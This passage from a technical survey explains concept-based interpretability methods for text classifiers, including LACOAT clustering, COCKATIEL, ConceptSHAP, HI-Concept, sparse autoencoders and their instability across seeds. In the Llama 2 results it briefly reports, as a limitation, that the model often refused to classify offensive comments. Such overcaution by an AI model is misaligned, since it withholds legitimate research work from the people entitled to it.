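
The mapper picks the most probable cluster, even if another is almost as probable. If two clusters score 2.0 and 1.5 and all others score far lower, their probabilities are about 62% and 38%, but the reader sees only the first cluster.

In the example, "superb" might be assigned to a cluster of enthusiastic adjectives at layer 6. At the last layer, [CLS] might be assigned to a cluster of whole reviews that praise the acting, and LACOAT shows five of them. ChatGPT then receives the input review and these five, with a request for a concise summary of the most prominent relation among them. It might answer that they all praise performances.

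### Two predictions that went wrong

Yu and colleagues apply this method to a real review that BERT labelled positive, although it is negative and calls something a laughing stock. The five training sentences from its cluster were mixed. One was about a film that "manages to charm", and another was about a film that "never quite lives up to its promise". ChatGPT found no clear relation among the five. Yu and colleagues regard such a mixed cluster as a warning that the prediction may be wrong.

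They then used TextAttack, a tool that searches for small edits that change a model's prediction, to replace "laughing" with "kidding". The prediction became negative, the review moved to another cluster, and ChatGPT now wrote that the sentences all expressed criticism. (Yu and colleagues write in their appendix that the new prediction is positive, but this must be a mistake, because the original prediction was already positive.) This result is encouraging because an explanation should change when the prediction does, but it is only one example.

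In the other case, RoBERTa labelled a harmless comment containing religious and cultural terms as toxic. The cluster was full of insults and slurs. Yu and colleagues suspect the model had learned to associate religion with toxicity. If so, LACOAT helped uncover a serious bias that highlighted words alone might not have made clear. Confirming this would require replacing the religious terms with neutral ones and checking whether the label changes.

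### How many clusters match one class

No list of correct clusters exists for a classifier, so Yu and colleagues tested the modules against class labels. They counted a cluster as belonging to a class if more than 90% of its tokens had that class label or came from texts with that label. The table gives the share of such clusters at the last layer. XLM-R is a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, and Llama 2 is a general language model that they prompted to classify texts without fine-tuning it.

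| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | XLM-R | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 87% | 83% | 86% | – |
| Sentiment | 78% | 95% | 94% | 67% |
| Toxicity | 88% | 99% | 96% | 45% |
| MNLI | 0% | 82% | 58% | – |

The 45% for Llama 2 comes from the paper's cluster counts (69 non-toxic and 21 toxic out of 200). The paper's text gives 83%, which doesn't match those counts.

Clusters that match a class are more common in later layers. For RoBERTa's sentiment classifier, Yu and colleagues counted 45 such clusters out of 400 at layer 0, 141 at layer 8 and 352 at layer 9. This fits the usual view that fine-tuning mostly changes the upper layers.

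High percentages at the last layer are weaker evidence for LACOAT than they look. The classification head needs [CLS] vectors that are easy to separate by class, so clusters of those vectors will mostly contain one class even if their texts have nothing else in common. Three hundred positive reviews could form a cluster simply because the model assigns them all the same confidence. A reader shown five of them would learn little more than that the model had grouped the review being explained with others it classifies as positive. A useful explanation would show what distinguishes one positive cluster from another, which class labels can't do.

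The 0% for BERT on MNLI is more worrying. BERT was right 84% of the time on this task, so its last [CLS] vector must contain a good deal of information about the answer. Yu and colleagues suggest that BERT may have failed to capture such a complex task, but it seems more likely that the clusters missed this information. If so, a model can rely on information that clustering does not pick up at all.

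Yu and colleagues tested the attributor by checking whether the most influential token of a training text was in a cluster of the predicted class. For sentiment, it was more than 99% of the time at the last layer of all three fine-tuned models. However, [CLS] receives all the attribution there, so any sensible attribution method would have picked the same token. For BERT the figure was only 32% at layer 9 because few clusters at that depth belong to a class. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether integrated gradients picks the right words.

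### When the mapper picks the wrong cluster

To test the mapper, Yu and colleagues trained it on 90% of the clustered vectors and checked whether it assigned the other 10% to the clusters they had come from. These are the results for BERT:

| Task | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 12, right cluster in top two | Layer 12, right cluster in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 100% | 99% | 93% | 84% | 94% | 99% |
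| Sentiment | 100% | 97% | 83% | 68% | 83% | 94% |

Layer 0 is easy for the mapper because the vectors do not yet depend on context, so it only has to recognise the word. By the last layer, the vectors have crowded into a narrow part of the space and the clusters lie close together. Yu and colleagues reasoned that if this crowding causes the errors, the right cluster should be among the mapper's next choices, and it usually was. Five clusters picked at random out of 400 would include the right one only about 1% of the time. The mapper thus often picks a wrong cluster that is close to the right one. It did worse with XLM-R on sentiment, where its first choice was right 55% of the time and its first five choices included the right cluster 92% of the time.

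If the mapper assigns a prediction to the wrong cluster, the reader gets a coherent but wrong explanation. Suppose the invented film review belongs with reviews that praise the acting, but the mapper picks a neighbouring cluster of reviews that praise the ending. The reader sees five sentences about endings and concludes that the "quietly devastating" last scene made the review positive. The reader sees no sign of the error, because the neighbouring cluster is probably positive too. ChatGPT's summary is based on the same five sentences, so it repeats the mistake.

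On this test, the mapper puts about a third of the vectors from BERT's sentiment classifier in the wrong cluster at the layer that Yu and colleagues consider most informative. The mapper may do worse on new reviews, because the test vectors were also used to form the clusters. Showing the top few clusters with their probabilities would at least make the uncertainty visible. When Dalvi and colleagues used a similar classifier to label new words, they kept only assignments with a probability above 0.97.

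### What human readers thought of the explanations

In the first of two human studies, Yu and colleagues gave four annotators 50 samples with explanations and asked five questions about each. The appendix mentions 100 samples, but the published answers add up to 50. The table counts samples by the annotators' combined answer.

| Question | Yes / helps | Neutral | No / hinders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cluster related to the text? | 48 | – | 2 |
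| Does the cluster help you understand the prediction? | 44 | 6 | 0 |
| Does the written summary help you understand it? | 17 | 29 | 4 |
| Does the summary describe the cluster accurately? | 22 | – | 28 |
| Is the summary relevant to the task? | 23 | – | 27 |

The cluster helped annotators far more often than the ChatGPT summary meant to make it easier to understand. Yu and colleagues write that the summary was mostly helpful when the model was right, but it helped for only 16 of those 28 samples. When the model was wrong, the summary helped for 1 of 22 samples, while the cluster helped for 17. ChatGPT mostly wrote that it saw no relationship in those cases, and most annotators found this a hindrance.

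A summary can also obscure evidence of why a model made an error. A part-of-speech tagger labelled "deputy" as a noun where it was an adjective. The cluster contained both nouns and adjectives, which suggests that the model had not learned to separate them, but the summary described all the words as nouns.

The annotators knew what the model had predicted and said only whether the cluster felt helpful. Their answers therefore measure plausibility, and an explanation from a wrong neighbouring cluster could have scored just as well. The annotators agreed only modestly on whether the cluster helped, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even this is probably too high, because Yu and colleagues compared each annotator's answer with a combined answer that included it.

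In the second study, four annotators ranked three explanations for each of 100 samples: LACOAT, highlighted words from integrated gradients, and COCKATIEL, which finds concepts as directions in the hidden state. LACOAT's average rank across annotators was equal to or better than that of both other methods for 89% of the samples. For individual annotators, the figure ranged from 72% to 87%.

The 89% includes ties, so if every annotator had found all three explanations equally useful every time, all three methods would have scored 100%. The paper does not report how often LACOAT was rated strictly better. The annotators also saw LACOAT's explanations for layers 0, 6 and 12 but only one layer for each rival. Yu and colleagues defend this as showing each method in its best setting, but LACOAT's lead may come partly from showing more material.

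A harder test is to ask people to infer the prediction from the explanation alone. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, using 19 film reviews, about half of which the model had misclassified. Fourteen annotators saw a word cloud of the cluster for the most influential word, without the review, and guessed whether the model had predicted positive or negative. They were right 54% of the time with LACOAT's clustering, barely better than chance, and 78% of the time with a new method called CLVQ-VAE.

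CLVQ-VAE learns a fixed set of vectors and assigns each token to one of them. Another network then reconstructs the hidden states of a higher layer from these assignments. In the main setting for 12-layer models, the tokens come from layer 8 and the network reconstructs layer 12, so the groups have to reflect some of what the model computes between those layers. Ordinary clusters at layer 8 don't have this constraint. Yu and colleagues found that 259 of RoBERTa's 400 sentiment clusters at that layer mixed positive and negative. If the clustering baseline also used layer 8, which seems likely, readers had little chance of guessing the label. The 54% is therefore a poor guide to LACOAT's last-layer explanations, which show whole sentences from clusters that mostly match a class. But it does suggest that word clouds from middle layers are not much use on their own.

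### Clustering larger training sets

Ward's criterion needs the distance between every pair of vectors, and doubling the number of vectors roughly quadruples the number of pairs. With 200,000 vectors there are about 20 billion pairs, and Dalvi and colleagues estimate the memory needed at about 400 gigabytes.

*Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani, 2024) tested k-means as a less computationally demanding alternative. K-means starts with *K* provisional centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the centres stop moving. It never compares the vectors with each other, so memory use grows only in proportion to their number.

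They compared the methods on BERT models that they had fine-tuned to label words with grammatical or semantic tags. Alignment is the share of clusters in which at least 95% of the words have the same tag. Coverage is the share of tags that have at least one such cluster. Each table cell gives alignment, then coverage, at the last layer. The smaller samples contain 222,000 to 245,000 words, and the full datasets contain 797,000 to 923,000.

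| Tags | Hierarchical, smaller sample | K-means, same sample | K-means, full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 48% / 60% | 60% / 60% | 68% / 76% |
| Semantic tags | 47% / 51% | 59% / 60% | 68% / 67% |
| Detailed syntactic categories | 67% / 23% | 71% / 24% | 77% / 26% |

Hawasly and colleagues found that, for all three kinds of tag, k-means did at least as well as hierarchical clustering on the same data and improved further with more data. Yu and colleagues object that k-means assumes round clusters and so may miss irregular ones. The table shows no sign of this, but it covers only models trained to produce the same tags used to judge the clusters. Sentiment classifiers have no comparable set of tags for judging clusters.

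Two members of the LACOAT team have since moved away from hierarchical clustering as well. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) present VQLC, which learns a fixed set of vectors much as CLVQ-VAE does but works within a single layer. They compared the time and memory used by LACOAT, k-means and VQLC on film reviews with Qwen, a general language model. LACOAT took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 tokens, used 229 gigabytes of memory for 200,000, and failed beyond that. For 500,000 tokens, k-means needed about 7 minutes and 17.5 gigabytes, and VQLC about 9 minutes and 2.5 gigabytes. The memory figures are not quite comparable because LACOAT ran on ordinary processors and the others on graphics processors, but the difference is too large for that to matter.

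The methods that need less compute don't seem to make explanations of fine-tuned classifiers less faithful. When Yu, Garg and colleagues removed the assigned concept from RoBERTa's hidden state, the average change in the model's confidence differed by less than 0.02 between k-means, LACOAT and VQLC on each of three datasets. The choice of method mattered more on Llama 2, where VQLC did better than LACOAT and LACOAT did better than k-means each time.

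They also had three language models act as judges and rank the methods' concepts by how well the concepts fitted the output of the model being explained. VQLC had the best average rank in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, LACOAT in 3 and k-means in 1. K-means won by a wide margin on news topics with Llama 2, although removing its concepts there changed the model's confidence by only 0.01, the smallest effect in the comparison. The judges agreed less in that case than in any other for which the paper's main table reports agreement. Even so, the result is a reason not to take a judge's preference as evidence of faithfulness.

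### Where LACOAT works poorly

LACOAT also needs a minimum amount of data. Yu and colleagues found that with fewer than about 1,000 training instances, the clusters became sparse and incoherent. K-means and VQLC address the computational demands of large datasets, but they don't solve this problem.

Tasks that require reasoning across sentences are harder for LACOAT. The sentence pairs in an MNLI cluster may share a logical relation that is hard to see in a few examples and nearly impossible to see in a word cloud. Removing the main concept also changed only 9% of RoBERTa's predictions on MNLI, compared with 44% on sentiment. Yu and colleagues suspect that the relevant information is spread over several clusters. They suggest using the hierarchy that the clustering already produces, but leave this for later work.

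Results on Llama 2 were mostly weaker. Fewer clusters matched a class than for any of the fine-tuned models on the same task, and the most influential token was in a cluster of the predicted class only 71% of the time for sentiment and 44% for toxicity. However, at the last layer, the mapper found the right cluster more often than it did for XLM-R, both for sentiment (66% against 55%) and for toxicity (74% against 64%). Yu and colleagues report that Llama 2 often refused to classify offensive comments or gave an answer they could not read as a label. They also had to use the last token of the prompt in place of [CLS]. Without a fine-tuned Llama 2 for comparison, it is hard to tell whether LACOAT works poorly on large generative models or whether prompting produced less orderly hidden states.

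The written summaries also depend on the prompt. Yu and colleagues left the predicted label out because ChatGPT would otherwise justify even a wrong one, but small changes in the prompt's wording can still alter the summary. They suggest having several language models agree on a description. This might make the summaries more stable, but the models would still be describing whichever cluster the mapper had picked.

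LACOAT is also limited because it assigns each hidden state to exactly one cluster. The invented review praises the acting and complains about the plot, and the model's prediction may well depend on both. At the last layer, LACOAT must put the whole review in one cluster. It can then show other reviews with a similar mixture, or reviews that praise the acting, but it can't score the acting and the plot separately. K-means and VQLC have the same limit.

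## Finding concepts as directions in the hidden state

LACOAT has to assign each review to a single cluster, even if the review praises the acting and complains about the plot. Another family of latent methods treats the review's hidden state as a sum of directions, one per concept, each with its own strength. For example, praise for the acting could have a strength of 2 and complaints about the plot a strength of 1. Concept activation vectors are also directions, but finding them requires labelled examples, which these methods don't need.

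### Strengths times directions

Put the hidden states of *n* texts in a matrix *A*, one row per text, and choose a number of concepts *r*. The algorithm looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to *A*:

*A* ≈ *UW*ᵀ.

Each row of *U* lists the strengths of the *r* concepts in one text, and each column of *W* is the direction of one concept. K-means clustering has the same form, except that every row of *U* contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

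Suppose four reviews have these made-up hidden states. The last two columns give the solution for two concepts.

| Review | Hidden state | Strength of concept 1 | Strength of concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | (4, 3, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | (2, 4, 6) | 1 | 3 |

Non-negative matrix factorisation allows no negative numbers in *U* or *W*, so concepts can add to each other but never cancel out. This lets us solve the example by hand. Review 1 has a 0 in third place, so every concept present in it must too, and every concept present in review 2 must have a 0 in first place for the same reason. With only two concepts, one must therefore have the direction of review 1, (2, 1, 0), and the other the direction of review 2, (0, 1, 2). The 4 at the start of review 3 can then come only from concept 1, at strength 2, and the 2 at its end only from concept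 2, at strength 1. These strengths also give the correct middle number, 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3.

If negative numbers are allowed, many other solutions exist. For example, the directions (2, 2, 2) and (2, 0, −2) reproduce all four reviews exactly, with review 2 as half of (2, 2, 2) minus half of (2, 0, −2). If the original concepts were praise for the acting and complaints about the plot, the new ones would mean something like "both together" and "acting rather than plot". Many sets of directions reconstruct the hidden states equally well, and the method's constraints determine which set it returns. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has found the right concepts.

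Principal component analysis (PCA) requires directions at right angles to each other. It usually subtracts the average hidden state first, then chooses each direction to capture as much of the remaining variation as possible. Independent component analysis (ICA) does not require right angles. It makes the strengths as statistically independent as it can, so that one strength gives little information about the others. Both methods allow negative strengths and usually give every text a nonzero strength for every concept, which makes explanations long.

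### COCKATIEL

*COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) uses non-negative factorisation to explain text classifiers. It takes excerpts, such as all sentences of at least six words, from texts that the model assigns to one class. It then factorises the excerpts' hidden states, *A*, by minimising the squared difference between *A* and *UW*ᵀ. Each class therefore gets its own concepts.

The next step measures how much each concept matters to the classifier. COCKATIEL multiplies the concept strengths by random masks, rebuilds the hidden states and runs the rest of the classifier on them. If *Y* is the resulting output and *M*<sub>i</sub> is the mask for concept *i*, the concept's total Sobol index is

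*S*<sub>i</sub> = E[Var(*Y* | all masks except *M*<sub>i</sub>)] / Var(*Y*).

The numerator is the variation caused by changing only *M*<sub>i</sub> while the other masks stay fixed, averaged over their settings.

Suppose there are two concepts, each mask is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the output is 1 only when both concepts are present. The output is 1 a quarter of the time, so its variance is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. Switching concept 1 on and off gives a variance of 1/4 when concept 2 is present and 0 when it is absent, which averages to 1/8. The index for concept 1 is therefore (1/8) ÷ (3/16) = 2/3. Concept 2 has the same index, and the two add up to more than 1 because each includes the effect that the concepts have only in combination.

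Finally, COCKATIEL masks one word or clause at a time to find where a concept occurs in a text. Each time, it recomputes the hidden state, refits the strengths with the directions fixed, and scores the masked part by how much the concept's strength falls. If masking "superb" lowers the strength of praise for the acting from 2.0 to 0.5, "superb" scores 1.5. A person then looks at the highest-scoring parts and names the concept. The names for the three most important negative concepts in film reviews were "the worst movie", "middling movie" and "boring/stupid movie", which add little to the label "negative".

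Jourdan and colleagues also tested whether the concepts match human ones. They trained a RoBERTa classifier to predict whether a beer's overall rating was above 3 out of 5. The dataset includes 994 reviews in which annotators marked the passages about four aspects of the beer, but the classifier had no access to these labels. For each aspect, the researchers picked the concept whose location in the texts best matched the marked passages. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. ConRAT is a classifier that learns its own concepts during training, also from the overall rating alone.

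| Aspect | COCKATIEL, 10 concepts | COCKATIEL, 20 concepts | ConRAT, its better setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 59.7 | 69.4 | 55.3 |
| Aroma | 38.9 | 37.7 | 33.6 |
| Palate | 32.5 | 32.4 | 32.3 |
| Taste | 50.9 | 48.4 | 42.4 |
| Average | 45.5 | 47.0 | 40.9 |

COCKATIEL leads because it found more of the marked text (58% against 40%), although slightly less of what it highlighted was correct (41% against 44%). The scores are probably somewhat too high, because Jourdan and colleagues chose the best concept for each aspect on the same reviews they used for scoring. They also point out that the test does not measure how much each concept matters to the prediction, which they checked separately on film reviews. Removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices lowered the class score faster than removing them in random order.

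### ConceptSHAP

A few concepts may match human ideas well and still leave out most of what the classifier uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore proposed a completeness score, which measures how well the classifier works when it has only the concept strengths. A small neural network turns the strengths back into a hidden state, and the rest of the classifier, left unchanged, predicts the class from that. The score is

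completeness = (accuracy with concepts only − accuracy of guessing) / (normal accuracy − accuracy of guessing).

If a two-class model is right 90% of the time normally and 82% of the time with concepts only, completeness is (82 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.8.

Both accuracies are measured against the true labels, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the classifier and its concept-only version make the same predictions. Each could be right 90% of the time, yet they would disagree on 20% of texts if their errors fell on different texts. Recovery accuracy avoids this problem by comparing their predictions directly.

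Yeh and colleagues learn the directions and the small network together by maximising the probability of the true label. An extra term in the objective pulls each direction towards the parts of texts closest to it and pushes the directions apart, so that each concept has clear examples and differs from the rest.

ConceptSHAP then divides the completeness score among the concepts using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. If η(*S*) is the completeness of a set *S* of concepts and there are *m* concepts in all, concept *i* receives

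*s*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> |*S*|! (*m* − |*S*| − 1)! / *m*! × [η(*S* with *i*) − η(*S*)],

where the sum covers every set *S* that lacks *i*. This is the average amount the concept adds over all the orders in which the concepts could join the set. Suppose praise for the acting has a completeness of 0.6 on its own, complaints about the plot have 0.4, and the two together have 0.8. Praise for the acting adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is 0.5. Complaints about the plot get 0.3, and the two values add up to 0.8.

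To show why the whole set of concepts matters, Yeh and colleagues use a model whose output depends on whether an odd number of yes-or-no concepts is present. Leaving out a single concept reduces completeness from 1 to 0. They argue that TCAV might miss such concepts because it assumes a roughly linear relation between a concept and the output.

The calculation can be slow, though. Ten concepts have 1,024 subsets, and the strict definition requires finding the best network for each one. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) points out that training even one such network can take a long time.

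### HI-Concept

A complete set of concepts contains the information needed to recover the predictions, but removing one of them may still change nothing. *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* introduced HI-Concept to find concepts whose removal does change the prediction. HI-Concept builds on ConceptSHAP's set-up, and its training loss is

*L* = *L*<sub>pred</sub> + *L*<sub>reg</sub> + λ<sub>e</sub>*L*<sub>enc</sub> + λ<sub>c</sub>*L*<sub>cau</sub>.

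The prediction loss *L*<sub>pred</sub> penalises differences between the classifier's original output and its output from the concepts. *L*<sub>reg</sub> is a term from ConceptSHAP that encourages clear and distinct concepts, and *L*<sub>enc</sub> is the error in rebuilding the hidden state. The causality loss *L*<sub>cau</sub> is the negative of the total change in class probabilities when concepts are set to zero, so a larger change means a lower loss.

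The table shows results for BERT with ten concepts. Each cell gives recovery accuracy, then how many percentage points it changed on average when one concept was removed.

| Dataset | K-means | PCA | ConceptSHAP | HI-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 98.69% / 1.56 | 96.68% / 0.02 | 95.84% / 0.06 | 94.53% / 9.47 |
| News topics | 86.83% / 7.15 | 99.79% / 0.01 | 93.46% / 4.44 | 99.90% / 10.54 |

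Across three classifiers and two datasets, HI-Concept's concepts had the largest average effect on class probabilities in five of the six combinations. PCA recovered nearly all the news predictions, but its individual concepts had almost no effect. HI-Concept's concepts had a much larger effect, with almost no loss of recovery accuracy on news topics. When HI-Concept was trained without the causality loss, recovery accuracy was 99.92%, but the average effect was only 2.95 points.

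HI-Concept has an advantage in this test because it trains on nearly the same quantity that the test measures. Removing a concept also involves a learned network that rebuilds the hidden state from the remaining concepts. The causality loss trains this network to respond strongly when a concept is missing, so part of the measured effect may come from the network rather than the original classifier.

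In a human study, four annotators read 100 news articles with the model's predictions and picked up to three words they thought caused each prediction. HI-Concept gave these words an average impact score of 0.83, compared with 0.41 for ConceptSHAP. HI-Concept's explanations therefore agree better with people's expectations, which is evidence that they are plausible but not that they are faithful.

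### TopK sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a formula for the strengths, so it doesn't have to solve a new fitting problem for each text. For a hidden state *h*, a TopK autoencoder computes

*z* = TopK(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*h* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

*ĥ* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>.

TopK keeps the *k* largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each number in *z* is the activation of one unit, and the matching column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is that unit's direction. Training minimises the squared difference between *h* and its reconstruction *ĥ*.

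Suppose four units have values of 0.2, 1.5, −0.3 and 0.9 before TopK, and *k* is 2. Only the second and fourth units stay active. If their directions are (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and *b*<sub>dec</sub> is zero, the reconstruction is 1.5 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.9 × (0, 1) = (1.2, 1.8). For a true hidden state of (1, 2), the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

Because only a few units are active at once, there can be many more units than numbers in the hidden state. The directions may contain negative numbers, so the method works at any layer.

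### How ClassifSAE adapts the autoencoder to a classifier

An ordinary autoencoder is trained to reconstruct everything in the hidden state, including information that doesn't affect the class. Le Bail and colleagues designed ClassifSAE to concentrate the information relevant to the class in a small group of units. It uses one hidden state per text, which is the [CLS] vector for BERT-style models and the state of the token just before the label for generative models.

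The first addition is the small classifier that copies the explained model's predictions. It takes only the chosen group of units as input, which encourages the autoencoder to put the information that matters for the decision in that group and the rest in the other units. After training, only the units in the chosen group count as concepts.

The second addition penalises units that are active too often. Le Bail and colleagues noticed that some units were active on a very large share of the texts and were strongly correlated with each other. They set a target maximum activation rate γ, which was 0.1 in their experiments. In a batch of *B* texts, each unit may be active without penalty on the γ*B* texts that activate it most strongly, and any further activations add to the loss. With 200 texts and γ = 0.1, a unit that is active on 50 texts is penalised for its 30 weakest activations. Because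 the limit is only a penalty, a unit can exceed it when a batch contains many texts about its concept.

The full loss is a weighted sum of the reconstruction loss, the small classifier's loss and this penalty. ClassifSAE needs about 10,000 to 100,000 example sentences, far fewer than autoencoders for general language models usually need.

### The ClassifSAE benchmark

Le Bail and colleagues compared ClassifSAE with ICA, ConceptSHAP, HI-Concept and an ordinary TopK autoencoder. They used seven language models, from BERT to an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and four datasets: news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and tweet sentiment. They set each method to find 20 concepts. The table averages the published results over all models and datasets. The label-flip rate covers only texts that activate the removed concept. ConceptSim measures the similarity between texts that activate the same concept,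 and higher is better.

| Method | Recovery accuracy | Label-flip rate | ConceptSim, standardised | Texts that activate a concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 98.2% | 3.1% | 0.02 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 94.8% | 3.4% | 0.28 | 32% |
| HI-Concept | 99.2% | 21.0% | 0.12 | 51% |
| TopK autoencoder | 94.9% | 6.9% | 0.19 | 30% |
| ClassifSAE | 96.9% | 13.4% | 0.41 | 9% |

HI-Concept's concepts have the most influence on predictions, while ClassifSAE's are the most coherent. Le Bail and colleagues conclude that current methods do not fully reconcile influence with coherence. The breadth of the concepts probably explains part of this trade-off. A concept that is active in half of all film reviews may be close to "positive" itself, so removing it changes many predicted labels, but the reviews that activate it have little else in common. ClassifSAE limits how often a concept can be active, which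 rules out such broad concepts. In tests of ClassifSAE's two additions, the small classifier mainly increased the concepts' effect on predictions, and the activation limit mainly increased their coherence.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the model, which the averages don't show. For BERT, HI-Concept had a label-flip rate of 29.7%, compared with 9.9% for ClassifSAE. For Llama, HI-Concept's rate was 7.3%, lower than those of ClassifSAE (17.6%) and the ordinary autoencoder (16.0%). The case for using HI-Concept to explain a large generative model is therefore weaker than it appears from the averages.

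ClassifSAE was also the fastest of the three methods that use the model's predictions. For Llama on news topics, it trained in 14 minutes, compared with 46 for ConceptSHAP and 84 for HI-Concept. The other two have to run the later layers of the language model repeatedly during training, whereas ClassifSAE only needs stored hidden states and predicted labels.

### Using sparse autoencoders to study errors

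SAEfarer, the tool that Kerrigan and colleagues built for exploring a news classifier, helps users find the units most closely associated with a particular kind of error, such as labeling science and technology articles as business. For each unit, it calculates what percentage of the articles that activate the unit have this error, and it ranks the units by that percentage. Users can then read examples for a high-ranking unit, see how the model's class probabilities vary with the unit's activation, and type in new text to test a guess about what the unit means.

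The doctoral students who tried the tool mostly found the rankings helpful. Some thought the model's confusion on units with high error rates seemed reasonable, but the snippets didn't show whether the model or the article's original label was wrong. Others found units they couldn't interpret, and one said the quality of the autoencoders would limit the tool.

A unit's meaning can also depend on how strongly it fires. The passages that activated one unit most strongly were all about the Space Shuttle, but those that activated it more weakly included mentions of a person "shuttled" from a neglectful home and an aircraft carrier called Enterprise. The rankings treat strong and weak activations alike, so many of the errors linked to that unit might be unrelated to space.

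Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings show correlation, not causation. With thousands of units to rank, some will also have high error rates by chance, especially if few articles activate them. The next step would be to remove a unit with a high error rate from the hidden state and check whether the errors go away.

### The number of concepts and the choice of layer

As with LACOAT's clusters, someone has to choose the number of concepts. The HI-Concept study tried between 3 and 100. Removing a concept usually had the largest effect when the number of concepts was close to the number of classes, but then a concept may largely duplicate a class. Using more concepts improved recovery accuracy and usually made the concepts more coherent, but each had less effect. In the beer test, going from 10 to 20 concepts raised COCKATIEL's F1 for appearance by almost ten points and lowered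 it slightly for the other three aspects.

The size of a sparse autoencoder also affects how specific its concepts are. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, cite evidence that small autoencoders tend to learn general concepts and larger ones more specific concepts. The number of concepts a classifier is reported to "use" therefore depends on the method's settings as well as on the classifier.

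Non-negative factorisation also requires hidden states without negative values, because a sum of non-negative numbers can never be negative. Hidden states in BERT-style models normally contain negative values, so Jourdan and colleagues added a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zeros, inside RoBERTa's classification head before fine-tuning it. This is easy when training a new classifier. Explaining an existing one requires either finding a layer whose outputs are already non-negative or changing the model, in which case the explanation applies to the changed model.

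### Dead units and split concepts

A dead unit is one that has stopped activating for any input, which leaves the autoencoder with fewer concepts than its size suggests. A common remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains dead units to reconstruct whatever the active units missed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) applies this loss to any unit inactive for more than 20 batches in a row. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) instead filters out collapsed units after training. It keeps a unit only if the direction that activates it and the direction it adds to the reconstruction have a cosine similarity above 0.1.

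Splitting is harder to detect because every fragment of a concept can itself look like a reasonable concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, age and colour. In Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden states for such a concept lie along a curve or curved surface, and the days of the week form a loop. An autoencoder can cover the whole shape with a small group of units together, or it can give separate units to different parts of it. Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders do a mix of both, splitting some parts too finely and covering others several times over.

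A film-review classifier might represent enthusiasm with one unit for mild approval, another for strong praise and several overlapping units in between. Removing one unit could have little effect because the others remain, and a reader might wrongly conclude that enthusiasm doesn't matter.

A related problem is absorption, in which a specific unit suppresses a more general one. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "tennis" unit that should be active whenever a "tennis racket" unit is, but may be inactive because of absorption. It also describes a softer form, in which the general unit weakens as the specific one strengthens. Both forms regularly damaged the concept hierarchies in the paper's experiments, which used images. If the same happened in a film-review classifier, a unit for praise of the acting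 might be inactive on reviews that praise a child actor, and its examples would not show that such reviews were missing.

### Different concepts from different random seeds

Autoencoder training starts from random weights, so a different random seed can lead to different concepts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They counted a unit as shared if comparing encoder weights and comparing decoder weights both matched it to the same unit in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. The share was 42% for Pythia-160M, a small language model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with a larger autoencoder.

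Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched units only slowly. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of an average autoencoder's units still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in another run responded to characters inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss concepts that a reader would find meaningful.

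Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often each unit reappeared across runs. They call a unit stable if a similar one appears in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appears in at most 5%. The table compares types of autoencoder, each with 16,384 units. The ReLU type sets negative activations to zero and penalises large ones, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each unit, and hierarchical TopK trains for several values of *k* at once.

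| Type | Active units per token | Variation explained | Stable units | Unstable units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

These figures look better than those of Paulo and Belrose, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compare only the decoder directions. Both studies found that TopK autoencoders become less consistent as *k* rises. More training makes them more consistent, but about 8% of units in the main TopK setting were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

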